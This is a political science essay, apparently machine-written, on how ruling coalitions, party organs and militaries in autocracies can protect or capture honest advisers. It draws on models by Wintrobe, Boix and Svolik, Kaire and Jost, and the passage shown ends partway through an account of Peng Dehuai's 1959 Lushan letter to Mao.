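# Elite coalitions and collective leadership as protectors of independent advice in autocracies

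## Why rulers get bad advice and what an independent adviser would need

An autocracy is a state whose citizens have no regular opportunity to replace their government by voting. Its ruler may be called president, king, chairman or general secretary, but no ruler governs alone. Ministers, generals, police chiefs, party secretaries and relatives run the parts of the state that one person cannot, and the ruler needs enough of them to stay loyal. These people are the regime's insiders, or elites. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) uses the term "ruling coalition" for the ruler and the insiders whose joint support keeps the regime in power.

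Rulers need advisers: statisticians, economists, intelligence analysts, military planners and, in a few governments, AI systems. Advisers are independent if they can report unwelcome findings without losing their jobs, their access to data, control over the wording of their reports or their freedom. In a democracy, courts, newspapers and opposition parties give advisers some protection. Autocracies mostly lack these, so any protection has to come from people inside the regime who have some power over the ruler.

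### Why subordinates say what the ruler wants to hear

An official who brings bad news to an autocrat takes a personal risk, because the ruler may read the news as disloyalty and nobody can stop the ruler from sacking or jailing the messenger. Praise carries no such risk and often leads to promotion. In an open society, a newspaper would sooner or later print the real figures and expose the flatterer. But *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a free press also shows citizens how badly the government performs and how many others are angry about it, which is dangerous for the ruler. The alternative is to rely on secret services, which in effect means sharing power with them. The survey gives the example of Hosni Mubarak, who seemed unaware of how unpopular he was the day before he lost power in Egypt in February 2011. It also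 cites Vladimir Putin, who ordered the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 apparently on poor intelligence about both Ukraine's forces and his own.

This problem is usually called the dictator's dilemma, a name the economist Ronald Wintrobe gave it in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship. The more people fear a ruler, the less they dare to say anything displeasing, so the ruler knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him their prizes, and their delegates applauded him after dinner. Nero had no way to tell admiration from fear, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

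Wintrobe's conclusion holds only in part. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which repression both hides discontent and makes it easier to suppress. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler is popular, and *q* the chance that the public cheers if he is not. After hearing cheers, the ruler should put his chance of being popular at *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). If *p* is 40 percent, cheering raises his estimate to about 87 percent in a mild regime, where *q* is 10 percent. In a harsh regime, where *q* is 90 percent, cheering raises it only to about 43 percent, so he learns almost nothing from it. Yet the harshest rulers in the model survive, because they already have security forces in place and deploy them whether or not there is a threat. The ruler in most danger is moderately repressive and gambles that the cheers are sincere.

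So fear always keeps information from a ruler, but he does not always lose his position as a result. Police can break up a demonstration that he did not foresee, which limits his need for an honest adviser on the public mood. Force helps him much less on other subjects. If a grain forecast is false, for example, police cannot supply the missing grain.

Flattery can arise without terror, as Prendergast (1993) showed for ordinary firms in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who has a rough estimate of some number and an employee who can work to find a better one. If nobody ever learns the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close the answer comes to the boss's own estimate, so the employee does best by trying to work out what the boss thinks instead of what the number is.

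The same blog post fairly objects that a boss in this position ought to hide his opinion, while real bosses with yes-men usually announce theirs. The model therefore leaves something out, perhaps the wish to display dominance. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honest reports out of the employee. This remedy depends on the boss honouring the contract, which a firm's employee can enforce in court but an adviser to an autocrat usually cannot.

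Rulers also choose advisers badly because they have reason to distrust competent ones. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a lieutenant judges how serious a threat to the ruler is, then decides whether to stay loyal or take a bribe and change sides. A competent lieutenant who sees a strong threat is rarely mistaken, so changing sides carries little risk. An incompetent one is more likely to be reacting to a false alarm and to be punished for backing the loser. If weak and strong threats are equally likely, a lieutenant who correctly identifies 20 percent of weak threats will demand a bribe worth at least 80 percent of the punishment, while one who identifies 90 percent will accept 10 percent. A nervous ruler may therefore prefer a loyal but mediocre adviser even before anyone has delivered bad news.

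### Five things someone must protect

State auditors have thought harder than most advisers about what independence requires, because their job is to tell governments what went wrong. In 2007 their international association, INTOSAI, endorsed eight principles, now published as the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019) ("SAI" stands for supreme audit institution, a country's top auditor). The principles cover the auditor's tenure, legal immunity, funding and access to documents, the freedom to choose what to examine and how, the freedom to decide what to report and when to publish it, and follow-up on reports. According to the declaration, no audit office meets all its detailed provisions. Five of the issues it covers also apply to any adviser to a ruler.

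Suppose, as an invented case, that a statistician in an agriculture ministry forecasts a grain harvest of 18 million tonnes, but the ruler has promised 25 million in a speech. If the forecast is right, the state must cancel exports and buy food abroad before winter. The ruler, or a minister who fears the ruler, can attack the forecast at five points.

- Appointment and dismissal. The minister moves the statistician to a provincial office in June and promotes a deputy who has never forecast a bad year. No one needs to alter a figure.
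- Access to data. Provincial governors stop sending crop samples, or send only those from the best fields. The statistician keeps the post and can no longer do the work.
- Method. An order tells the office to count grain standing in the fields instead of grain that reaches the barns. If more than a quarter of the crop usually rots or spills, 25 million tonnes in the field and 18 million in the barn can both be accurate, and only the larger number goes into the report.
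- Audience. The forecast goes to the ruler's private office and stops there. The ministers who will have to find the missing food never see it.
- Safety after bad news. The report reaches everyone, the harvest fails as predicted, and a prosecutor charges the statistician with sabotage. The next statistician draws the obvious lesson.

These attacks differ in how easily other insiders can notice them. A dismissal is hard to hide, but a change of method may look like a technical quarrel, and a minister who never receives a report may not know it exists. Insiders can object to the loss of honest figures only after they learn of it, so audience matters for the other four as well. If a ruling council receives the forecast directly each month, its members can at least ask why one has not arrived, or why the definition of a harvest has changed.

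*The Dictator Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2023) models how reports become distorted on their way up to a dictator and matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. The dictator in the model believes that the government is doing a reasonable, if not perfect, job. The match to this one series of figures shows that the mechanism is consistent with the record, but it does not prove that false reports caused the Soviet failures.

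### Why a written guarantee is not enough

The obvious remedy is a law that forbids all five attacks. Egypt had a law against one of them, dismissal. When Hisham Geneina became head of the state's Central Auditing Organization in 2012, the law barred anyone from removing him during his first four years. The constitution also protected the post, according to Al-Monitor (2016). In July 2015 President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi decreed that he could dismiss the heads of oversight bodies on grounds of national security. That December Geneina told a newspaper that corruption had cost the country about 600 billion Egyptian pounds. He later explained that the total covered four years.

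Sisi appointed a commission, which quickly concluded that Geneina had misled the public (DW, *Egypt sacks top auditor after corruption claims*, 2016). In March 2016 Sisi dismissed him, although the article of law that forbade this was still in force (Abdel Salam, *The Limits of Fighting Corruption in Egypt*, 2016). In July a court sentenced Geneina to a year in prison and fined him for spreading false news. In 2018 a military court sentenced him to another five years over a later interview about election interference and documents said to incriminate military leaders (International Commission of Jurists, 2018).

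Geneina's case was an imperfect test of the law because he had taken his findings to the press, which his predecessors had not done, and Abdel Salam allows that the headline figure may have been an overreach. Still, the statute did not require tact. Nobody with power wanted it enforced, and Abdel Salam writes that no political force came to Geneina's defence.

Article 4 of the Chinese Communist Party's constitution gives every member the right to offer "well-founded criticism" of any party organization or member at party meetings, and states that no party body, including the Central Committee, may take that right away (English text in China Daily, 2023). Article 3 requires members to uphold Xi Jinping's "core position" in the party. A member who criticizes Xi for a serious mistake can cite Article 4 but could be accused of violating Article 3, and party bodies decide which article prevails.

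Svolik traces this weakness to the nature of dictatorship, where no independent authority can enforce agreements among the people at the top and violence remains the last resort for settling their disputes. Boix and Svolik (2009) add in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that a ruling group will not create such an authority, because it would limit the power the group wants to keep. A promise to an adviser therefore holds only as long as breaking it would hurt the ruler.

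### Who could make the ruler pay

Insiders are the people who can impose that penalty, mainly through a credible threat to replace the ruler by vote, coup or mass defection. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by unconstitutional means he could identify. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32. The count excludes rulers who died in office or left by a regular procedure. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites an estimate that coups account for only about a third of exits of all kinds.

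Insiders come in three main kinds, though one person may belong to more than one.

The inner circle is the ministers, security chiefs, relatives and business allies who deal with the ruler in person. They can withhold cooperation, warn one another, or switch their support to a rival. One member acting alone can usually do little, and approaching another is dangerous because that person may tell the ruler.

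Party organs are committees with a fixed membership, regular meetings and rules for making decisions. Where the rules are binding, members can demand to see a report, outvote their head, or vote him out. Regular meetings also help them notice when the ruler is bypassing them.

The military can depose a ruler, as officers did to Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966, or stop obeying him. In Romania in December 1989, the army refused to keep using force against protesters, and within days Nicolae Ceaușescu was shot by firing squad after a summary trial.

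The Chinese and Soviet cases depend on the party organs, which form a pyramid in both systems. A congress chooses a Central Committee, which elects a smaller Politburo to run the country between the committee's meetings. In China a still smaller group, the Politburo Standing Committee, sits above the Politburo and has had seven members since 2012. The Soviet Politburo, known as the Presidium from 1952 to 1966, had roughly a dozen full members and did the work that the Standing Committee does in China. The general secretary (first secretary in Nikita Khrushchev's time) heads the whole structure. The larger bodies formally choose the smaller ones, but the people at the top usually settle the list of names first.

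China's Central Committee has had about 205 full members since 2012. Its October 2026 session was attended by 162 members, according to the official communique in People's Daily (2026). The armed forces answer to the party through a separate Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, so a Chinese general is a party insider as well as a soldier.

The means these insiders have of restraining a ruler are drastic, and none of them would stage a coup just to save a statistician. If they defend an adviser, it is probably because they need the figures themselves, whether to run a ministry, to avoid blame for a famine, or to check whether the ruler is deceiving them. But an insider with those motives may also want the figures to favour his own ministry, and the power that stops a ruler from dismissing a forecaster can also be used to install a friendlier one. Political scientists call it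 capture when one insider or group controls an adviser and bends the advice to its own ends.

An AI adviser would avoid some of these pressures because it has no career or family to threaten. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that AI systems lack the psychology that makes punishment work on people, so fear of prison will not make a forecasting system raise an estimate from 18 million to 25 million. But its owner can still replace it, cut off its data, change its settings or restrict who reads its output, perhaps more quietly than with a human office. The owner can also punish the engineers who run it.

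This raises the questions of when insiders protect honest advice from a ruler who would rather not hear it, and when they take control of the adviser instead. Both questions apply to human and machine advisers.

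## How insiders can constrain a ruler, in theory and in the data

Removing a ruler is a clumsy way to enforce an agreement. A minister who thinks the ruler is cheating him cannot go to court, so he can either put up with it or join a plot that may get him killed. Boix and Svolik modeled mathematically how a bargain between a ruler and his insiders can last when rebellion is the only penalty, and what changes when both sides can see the same accounts. The formulas below follow the 2009 working version of their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2013.

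### A bargain over something only the ruler can see

The ruler in the model controls a share λ (lambda) of all political power, and many local notables each control a small part of the rest. To stay in office, the ruler needs a coalition that holds at least a share κ (kappa) of the power, so he recruits just enough notables, the insiders, to make up the difference, μ (mu) = κ − λ. If κ is 60 percent and the ruler controls 10 percent, the insiders must hold the other 50 percent.

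In return, he promises them a share of the benefits of governing, which may be revenue, jobs or policies they want. Each ally should receive β (beta) for every unit of power he holds, so the allies' total share is μβ. The benefits to be divided are 1 in a good year and 0 in a crisis. The probability of a good year is written π (pi).

Every year then runs in the same order:

1. Chance settles whether the year is good or a crisis.
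2. The ruler alone sees the result. He reports it to the allies, truthfully or not, and pays them or fails to.
3. The allies see the report and the payment, but not the benefits themselves.
4. If the payment is missing, each ally hears privately what a challenger would offer him, then joins the challenger or stays with the ruler.
5. A successful rebellion ends the ruler's time in office. After a failed one, he replaces the rebels with other notables and carries on.

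Suppose the country depends on grain exports, and the ruler tells his ministers that the harvest has failed and there is nothing to share. He may be telling the truth, or he may have sold the grain and kept the money. The ministers receive nothing in either case and cannot tell which happened. If they threaten to punish him for lying, they therefore have to carry out the threat even when the harvest really has failed.

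Whether the ruler cheats depends on what he stands to lose. Let φ (phi) be the chance that unpaid allies succeed in removing him, and let V be the value to him of still being in power next year. His discount factor, δ (delta), is what one unit of benefit next year is worth to him today. A ruler with a δ of 0.70 regards 1 next year as equal to 0.70 now, and a less patient ruler has a lower δ. Cheating in a good year gains him μβ at once, but with probability φ it costs him his future in office. He keeps the bargain if

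φδV ≥ μβ.

### What shared facts change

V depends on whether the allies can check the ruler's story. If they cannot, every genuine crisis exposes him to a rebellion, which makes his position less valuable:

V = π(1 − μβ) / (1 − δ[1 − φ(1 − π)]).

Substituting this into the first condition and solving for δ shows how patient the ruler has to be:

δ ≥ μβ / (μβ + φ(π − μβ)).

Now suppose that some body shows the allies the true size of the benefits every year. They no longer need to rebel when the ruler reports a real crisis. They still threaten to do so if he withholds payment in a good year or bypasses the body, because they can observe both. His future is now worth V = π(1 − μβ) / (1 − δ), and the condition becomes

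δ ≥ μβ / (μβ + πφ(1 − μβ)).

This threshold is always lower than the one without the body, so some rulers who would otherwise cheat will keep the bargain. The table gives an example in which four years in five are good (π = 0.8) and the allies' share is half of the benefits (μβ = 0.5).

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds (φ) | Lowest δ at which the ruler complies, without shared facts | Lowest δ at which he complies, with shared facts | What a ruler with δ = 0.70 does |
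|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.735 | 0.676 | Complies only if the facts are shared |
| 0.2 | 0.893 | 0.862 | Cheats in both cases |

The ruler's incentives explain the result in the first row. By cheating he gains 0.5 today. With shared facts, his future in office is worth about 1.33, and the expected loss from a rebellion is 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.33, or 0.56, which is more than he gains by cheating. Without shared facts, he may soon lose his position over a bad harvest he did not cause, so his future in office is worth only about 1.04. The expected loss is then 0.44, and cheating leaves him better off.

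Honest rulers benefit from shared facts too. A ruler with a δ of 0.80 would keep the bargain even if nobody could check his reports. But each year he would face a 20 percent chance of a crisis, followed by a rebellion with a 60 percent chance of success. His risk of removal would therefore be 12 percent a year, or about 72 percent over ten years. A body that confirms his bad news spares him this risk. Boix and Svolik conclude that both the ruler and the allies would want one.

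The formulas also show that the body's help is limited. For the ruler with a δ of 0.70, it makes a difference only if φ is between about 0.54 and 0.71. When φ is higher, the fear of rebellion is enough to keep him honest without the body. When it is lower, he cheats even though his allies know exactly what he has taken, because the threat of rebellion is too weak to deter him.

### Why a stronger ruler is harder to remove

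The chance of a successful rebellion depends partly on how many allies have to join. Take the country where a government needs 60 percent of the power. The ruler's coalition holds exactly 60 percent, which leaves 40 percent with notables outside it. A rival coalition made up of those outsiders must therefore win over another 20 points from the ruler's own allies. In symbols this is 2κ − 1, and as a fraction of the allies it is

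ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

If the ruler controls 10 percent himself, his allies hold 50 percent and a challenger needs two-fifths of them to defect (ρ* = 0.4). If he controls 35 percent, he has fewer allies, who hold only 25 percent, and a challenger needs four-fifths of them (ρ* = 0.8).

Each ally has to guess what the others will do. If they all knew what the challenger was offering, a wide range of offers could lead either to a rebellion or to none, depending only on what each ally expected of the rest. Boix and Svolik's model has a single outcome because they assume that each ally hears a slightly different version of the offer, as people do when they plot in secret. An ally joins the challenger if the offer he hears is worth more than ρ*(r + b), where r is the punishment for a failed rebellion and b is what the ruler is paying him. Higher pay and harsher punishment both raise this threshold,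 so a ruler can substitute one for the other.

Allies the ruler has cheated receive nothing, so their b is 0. Suppose the punishment r is 2 and the challenger's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. A rebellion against the ruler who controls 10 percent succeeds if the offer exceeds 0.8, which happens 60 percent of the time. Against the ruler who controls 35 percent, the offer must exceed 1.6, which happens 20 percent of the time. These probabilities are the two values of φ in the table.

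The table keeps the allies' total share at half, which favours the conclusion that strong rulers cheat. The stronger ruler's allies have half as much combined power as the weaker ruler's. If each unit of power brought the same share as before, their total share would fall to a quarter, and the ruler would gain less by cheating. The thresholds would then be 0.694 without shared facts and 0.676 with them, and a ruler with a δ of 0.70 would narrowly keep the bargain in both cases. Boix and Svolik acknowledge that this makes the effect of the ruler's own power on the thresholds ambiguous.

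In this example, the ambiguity disappears once a ruler controls more than 40 percent, because nobody can then assemble 60 percent without him. φ falls to zero, both thresholds rise to 1, and no ruler who values the present above the future keeps his word. Boix and Svolik place Stalin in this position after the purges of 1936 to 1938, when the Politburo's formal rules stayed much the same but he decided who attended the important meetings.

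### From shared facts to an honest adviser

Boix and Svolik write about institutions such as regular reviews of revenue and spending or a council that must hear major policies. The 2013 abstract lists parties, legislatures and advisory councils. Boix and Svolik do not discuss whether a statistician or an auditor can do an honest job, so reading their fact-revealing body as an honest adviser is an inference from the model and needs some care.

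In the model, the ruler already knows the truth and his allies do not, so an adviser who reports only to the ruler makes no difference, however honest he is. This is nearly the opposite of Wintrobe's dilemma, in which fear keeps the ruler ignorant. A ruler may value a private harvest forecast, but it gives his ministers a way to check him only if they receive it too.

The model also covers only one kind of fact, how much there is to share. Insiders have an interest in accurate figures for export earnings, currency reserves or the harvest because their own payments depend on those amounts. They have less interest in an accurate report on prison conditions, or on a policy that hurts only farmers. They may want such a report if they think the problem will eventually threaten the regime, but the model does not include that motive.

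Boix and Svolik further assume that the body reveals the benefits completely and that the allies notice any breach of its rules. A real statistics office makes mistakes, and if the finance minister controls its figures, the other ministers must again guess what the benefits are, and also whether the finance minister is reporting them honestly. The threat of rebellion also cannot deter a change of method that the ministers would not notice.

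### Benefits without enforcement

Many autocrats hand out ministries, seats and salaries without giving the recipients any means of keeping them. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a review of research on the subject, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) set two conditions for real power sharing. The ruler must share the spoils of office, and the arrangement must shift enough power that taking the spoils back would hurt him. They call an arrangement that meets only the first condition a pure transfer of spoils. Their clearest example is the oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula, where citizens receive well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics. These jobs do not help citizens resist if the government withdraws them.

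A well-paid seat on an advisory council fails this test if the ruler can close the council whenever he likes. Egypt's law protecting its chief auditor also failed, because Sisi faced no visible consequences for ignoring the law.

Meng and colleagues describe two kinds of enforcement. Institutional enforcement gives insiders control over some decision, or lets a third party such as a court rule against the ruler. After England's revolution of 1688, for instance, Parliament granted the Crown budgets for only one year and did not let the old budget continue by default, so the Crown had to ask for money every year. Courts in autocracies also occasionally rule against the government, and ignoring them can frighten off investors or damage the regime's legitimacy.

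But such institutions restrain a ruler only if he cannot easily dismantle them, and in most autocracies he can. He can fill a legislature or a high court with loyalists, or turn the party into his personal following. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22, in which a promise to delegate power through an institution is not believable because the institution is weak. Parties that existed before the regime took power usually have their own base of support, whereas those that a sitting president creates are usually under his control. Many autocratic parties do not survive their founder's death. Boix and Svolik report that between 80 and 90 percent of dictatorships from 1950 to 1990 had at least one party, but the figure does not measure how many of those parties could have restrained a ruler.

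Strong institutions can deter a ruler for a different reason. A small concession may grow into a far larger one than he intended, and if he foresees this he will refuse to make it. For example, an audit office that begins by checking provincial governors' accounts might later check his own.

Coercive enforcement relies on insiders' ability to use force, and an institution can sometimes help them coordinate. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, which Meng and colleagues summarize, a ruler's agents meet in a court or parliament and can tell one another when he has cheated one of them. Because each agent knows about the cheating and knows that the others know, they can punish him together. The ruler could far more easily isolate a cheated agent who had only his own word as evidence. The same logic might help an adviser, such as a forecaster, whom the ruler dismisses in front of the whole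 council, since all its members would witness it.

The blunter method is to let other people control armed men. A ruler who appoints a separate defence minister, instead of keeping the post himself or leaving it empty, gives that minister direct contact with the generals. The minister can then stage a coup if the ruler tries to take back what he promised, or even if the ruler has kept every promise. Meng and colleagues call this the threat-enhancing effect, and they think insiders probably rarely gain the power to defend themselves without also gaining some power to attack.

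A general strong enough to stop the ruler from jailing a statistician for honest advice is also someone the ruler has reason to fear. Meng and colleagues identify three conditions under which a ruler will share power despite this danger. The other side must be able to punish him for refusing to share and willing to leave him alone if he shares. He must also be willing to live with less money and less freedom of action.

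Owners of movable wealth can punish a ruler without violence by leaving, and Meng and colleagues cite research showing that the rule of law is better enforced in parts of China where foreign investors dominate. On the second condition, scholars disagree about the evidence from Africa after independence. Philip Roessler argues that bringing rivals into government equips them for a coup while the ruler's promises to them remain unreliable. Meng argues that a secure position gives them a stake in the regime and calms them. The disagreement is about how far insiders trust a ruler's promises, and Meng and colleagues say that researchers have barely begun to explain why insiders trust them in some regimes and not in others.

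The third condition can fail even when sharing power would keep the ruler safe for life. In one of Paine's models, a ruler who excludes his rivals and weakens them as much as he can will probably face a revolt eventually, but he delays it for a long time. What he takes in the meantime can be worth more to him than ruling permanently under constraint. So showing a ruler that honest public accounts would prolong his rule might not persuade him to allow them.

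### Why strong insiders may still do nothing

*Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines why coalitions that could resist a dictator's attempt to seize more power fail to do so. One answer is free riding, a problem the economist Mancur Olson made famous in the 1960s. If everybody benefits when someone restrains the ruler, each insider would prefer that someone else take the risk.

In the volunteer's dilemma, a standard textbook game, adding people who could each stop the ruler makes it less likely that any of them will. Suppose that any one insider could make the ruler back down by confronting him, but would suffer a personal loss half as large as the benefit each insider gets if the ruler backs down. A lone insider would always act. With two insiders who reason alike and don't know what the other will do, each acts half of the time, and there is a 25 percent chance that nobody does.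 With seven, the present size of China's Politburo Standing Committee, each acts only about 11 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 45 percent.

In Boix and Svolik's model, allies cannot gain by leaving a successful rebellion to others. Those who stay with a ruler who then falls receive nothing, while those who joined the challenger collect what he offered. This is a fair picture of a coup, where the winners divide the jobs, but it fits the defence of an adviser less well. If one minister protests and the ruler restores an honest harvest forecast, every minister can read it, including those who kept quiet. Each minister therefore has a reason to leave the protest to others, so insiders who would fight over who holds power might well let a statistician go to prison.

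Outside observers cannot easily tell how often free riding explains inaction, because insiders who do nothing may be waiting for one another to act, content with the ruler, or afraid that a colleague will report them.

*Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (Kaire 2022) examines this last possibility. Kaire argues that sharing power gives insiders the means to challenge a ruler, but that they also need cohesion, meaning that the regime contains few distinct interests. Divided insiders may not know that others share their discontent. For example, an army officer who never mixes with party officials has no safe way to find out what they think. Even if all the insiders want the ruler gone, they have to agree on what comes next. A weak faction has no guarantee that a stronger one will keep its promises afterwards, so it may be safer with the ruler. The stronger faction knows this, and also knows that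 the ruler can win over the weaker one by offering it little.

Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) is one of Kaire's examples. Presidents there depended on a powerful party elite and left office when their terms ended. Political reforms in 1977 and 1983 brought genuine opposition parties into the system and gave more power to local authorities. These new participants made presidents less dependent on the old elite. President Miguel de la Madrid (1982–1988) recalled that the party's old guard understood "they were not indispensable and that I had many options available". Later presidents pushed aside leaders from organized labour and the oil industry whom they had once needed.

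To measure this, Kaire collected data on 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017. Nine indicators cover power sharing, including whether a collective body chose the ruler, whether the legislature has real independence and whether the cabinet has been stable. Seven cover cohesion, such as whether the military is unified and whether only one of the army and the party holds influence. A statistical model combines each set into a score between 0 and 1, allowing the same institution to matter more in some regimes than in others. The insiders' capacity to act together is then

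power sharing + (cohesion × power sharing).

A regime with a power-sharing score of 0.8 and a cohesion score of 0.2 has a total of 0.96. One with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 has almost the same total, 0.95, although its insiders hold much less power. If power sharing is zero, the total is zero, however united the insiders are. North Korea comes close to this, since almost everyone with influence belongs to the same party but the leader shares very little power with them.

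The correlation between the two scores is only 0.23, and within about 30 percent of regimes they tend to move in opposite directions. So researchers will often be wrong if they count councils and ministries and assume that the people in them can work together. Kaire's measure also predicts repression better than two earlier measures of elite influence. Across autocracies from 1949 to 2008, stronger insiders were associated with better human rights scores. This is weak evidence that strong insiders may also protect advisers from prison, since the human rights scores measure how regimes treat their whole populations, not their officials.

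Kaire measures how well insiders could unite against a ruler, but insiders who could do that would not necessarily tolerate unwelcome findings. An independent judiciary and active interest groups both lower a regime's cohesion score because they add more interests, though both might help an honest auditor.

A larger coalition can therefore make a ruler either easier or harder to restrain. In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler who needs many allies is weaker because a smaller fraction of them can bring him down. Kaire and the volunteer's dilemma both suggest that a larger group will find it harder to act. A small committee whose members know one another and hold real power would have the best chance of restraining a ruler, but also of taking over his advisers.

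### What comparisons across countries show

Boix and Svolik tested their model using data on whether dictatorships had legislatures and how long their leaders lasted. They had no direct measure of the balance of power between rulers and insiders, so they used changes in how heavily a country relied on a few exports and the end of the Cold War, both of which were likely to shift that balance. Both affected the existence of legislatures as the model predicts. Leaders who ruled through institutions also lasted longer, and economic downturns did less to dislodge them.

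The second result is less secure because leaders who would last anyway may be the ones who can safely allow a legislature. Hecht writes in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) that empirical support for the idea that legislatures stabilize autocracies "remains limited", and points to the shortage of suitable data. Hecht has since provided a new measure of how much influence legislatures have over policy and state resources. It covers 6,814 country-years from 1946 to 2023 and gives a margin of uncertainty for each estimate.

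Decisions to start wars provide a different sort of evidence, because a ruler badly needs good advice on them. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) compared how often different kinds of dictatorship initiate military conflicts. Weeks argued that regime insiders in some dictatorships hold the leader to account for his foreign policy, contrary to the usual view that autocrats answer to nobody, and that what the insiders demand depends on who they are. Civilian insiders tend to be more sceptical of military force than officers are. In personalist regimes, where one man has taken control of appointments and security, no group of insiders can restrain him.

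The comparison supported this. Civilian regimes with insiders who could punish the leader started conflicts no more often than democracies did. Personalist rulers and military juntas started more.

Members of a junta can remove the leader, often more easily than civilian insiders can, yet juntas are still more warlike. Being answerable to insiders made leaders cautious only where the insiders were cautious. A military council could in principle protect an intelligence analyst who doubts that an invasion will succeed, but its members may dislike the report as much as the ruler does.

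Weeks's comparison covers who can punish the leader and how often he starts conflicts, but not what his advisers told him. A civilian politburo might avoid wars because its analysts speak freely, or because its members dislike risk and would vote against war whatever the analysts wrote. Only the first explanation involves independent advice, but both predict the same record of conflict.

*The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) examines how information reaches the leader, and distinguishes three ways of organizing the diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers who advise on national security. For example, the defence ministry might expect a neighbouring country to give way in a border dispute, while the embassy there has reported that it will fight. In what Jost calls an integrated system, both agencies have regular access to the leader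 and see each other's claims, so the diplomats can challenge the soldiers before he decides. In a siloed system, both can report to him separately, and neither has to answer the other's objections. In a fragmented system, the channels that should carry the embassy's report to the leader are weak or missing.

Jost finds that integrated systems lower the risk of miscalculation and that siloed and fragmented ones raise it. Integrated systems help partly because they bring in more information and partly because agencies compete, since an agency that expects a rival to check its figures has reason to get them right. In the problem of yes-men, the boss could judge an answer only by comparing it with his own opinion, but a rival agency gives him something else to compare it with.

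Jost, in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), extends the argument with data from many countries and detailed studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. He finds that neither regime type nor the leader's personality is enough to explain miscalculation. India and the United States are democracies, so the way a government organizes its advice can lead to miscalculation even where the press is free and voters can remove the leader.

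The book also explains why leaders put up with bad advice. Its chapter *An Institutional Theory of Miscalculation* (Jost 2024) describes a trade-off between good information and political security. The arrangements that provide the best information also strengthen the bureaucracy's ability to punish the leader, because agencies that meet regularly, share what they know and take part in decisions can work together against him. A leader who fears this will keep them apart and accept poorer reports in exchange for safety. Meng and colleagues similarly argue that whatever enables insiders to enforce a bargain can also enable them to overthrow the ruler.

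This trade-off makes Jost's results harder to interpret, because leaders choose their own advisory systems. Those who set up integrated ones may already feel secure or be inclined to listen, so they might have made fewer mistakes under any system. Detailed case studies can help by showing whether a particular warning reached the leader and what he did with it, but they cannot remove the problem from a comparison across many countries.

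Jost's categories also describe how information travels, but an adviser's independence depends on more than access. An intelligence chief may attend every meeting and still say what the leader wants to hear because his predecessor is in prison. Neither Jost's categories nor Weeks's regime types record whether officials who brought bad news kept their posts, or whether other insiders intervened to save them. Finding that out requires looking at particular rulers, the people who contradicted them and what the other insiders did next.

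## Lushan, 1959, when China's leaders abandoned an honest critic

In July 1959 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province, to correct the mistakes of an economic campaign that was already causing hunger. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, sat on the Politburo and had commanded China's forces in the Korean War. He told Mao Zedong, the party's chairman, much of what had gone wrong, and many of those present agreed with him. Within five weeks they had condemned him, and the campaign resumed.

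### What the leaders already knew

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward campaign in 1958. He wanted China to outproduce Britain and to reach communism before the Soviet Union, as Brown explains in *China's Great Leap Forward*. Officials merged villages into people's communes, where peasants worked in large brigades and ate in communal canteens. About 90 million people went to smelt iron and steel, many in small home-made furnaces, while crops lay unharvested.

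False figures hid the damage. Zhou Xiaozhou, the party secretary of Hunan province, told Peng how officials produced them. When local offices reported their harvests, their superiors replied that the numbers were not final, and repeated this until the local officials understood that they should send bigger ones. At a meeting in late 1958, some leaders put the year's grain harvest at 450 million tonnes and others at more than 500 million. Peng doubted both numbers, and Mao proposed publishing 375 million. At an exhibition in Pingjiang county, Peng found that the organizers had swapped the figures for 1957 and 1958 to make a decline look like growth.

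The state relied on such figures when it decided how much grain to buy from the villages. Peng telegraphed the Central Committee to recommend buying 45 million tonnes instead of 60 million. Buying 60 million tonnes would leave the countryside 84 percent of the harvest if it really was 375 million tonnes, but only 70 percent if it was 200 million.

Mao knew about the suffering too. In late autumn 1958 he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had led to epidemics, starvation and deaths, according to Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006). He also recognized that a major cause was officials' fear of being labeled "rightist", the party's term for people it thought lacked revolutionary zeal. He demanded corrections but would not abandon the Leap.

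### The letter of 14 July

Peng had just returned from a tour of Eastern Europe and asked his deputy, Huang Kecheng, to go to Lushan in his place, but Huang preferred to stay in Beijing. In the first days of the conference Peng spoke seven times in his discussion group. Peng was angry that his remarks did not reach Mao, and Zhou Xiaozhou suggested that he write a letter, according to *„Hundert Blumen“ auf dem Lushan*, a study of the conference (Hinrichs 2020). On 13 July Peng went to see Mao and found him asleep. Peng wrote the letter that evening and sent it the next morning.

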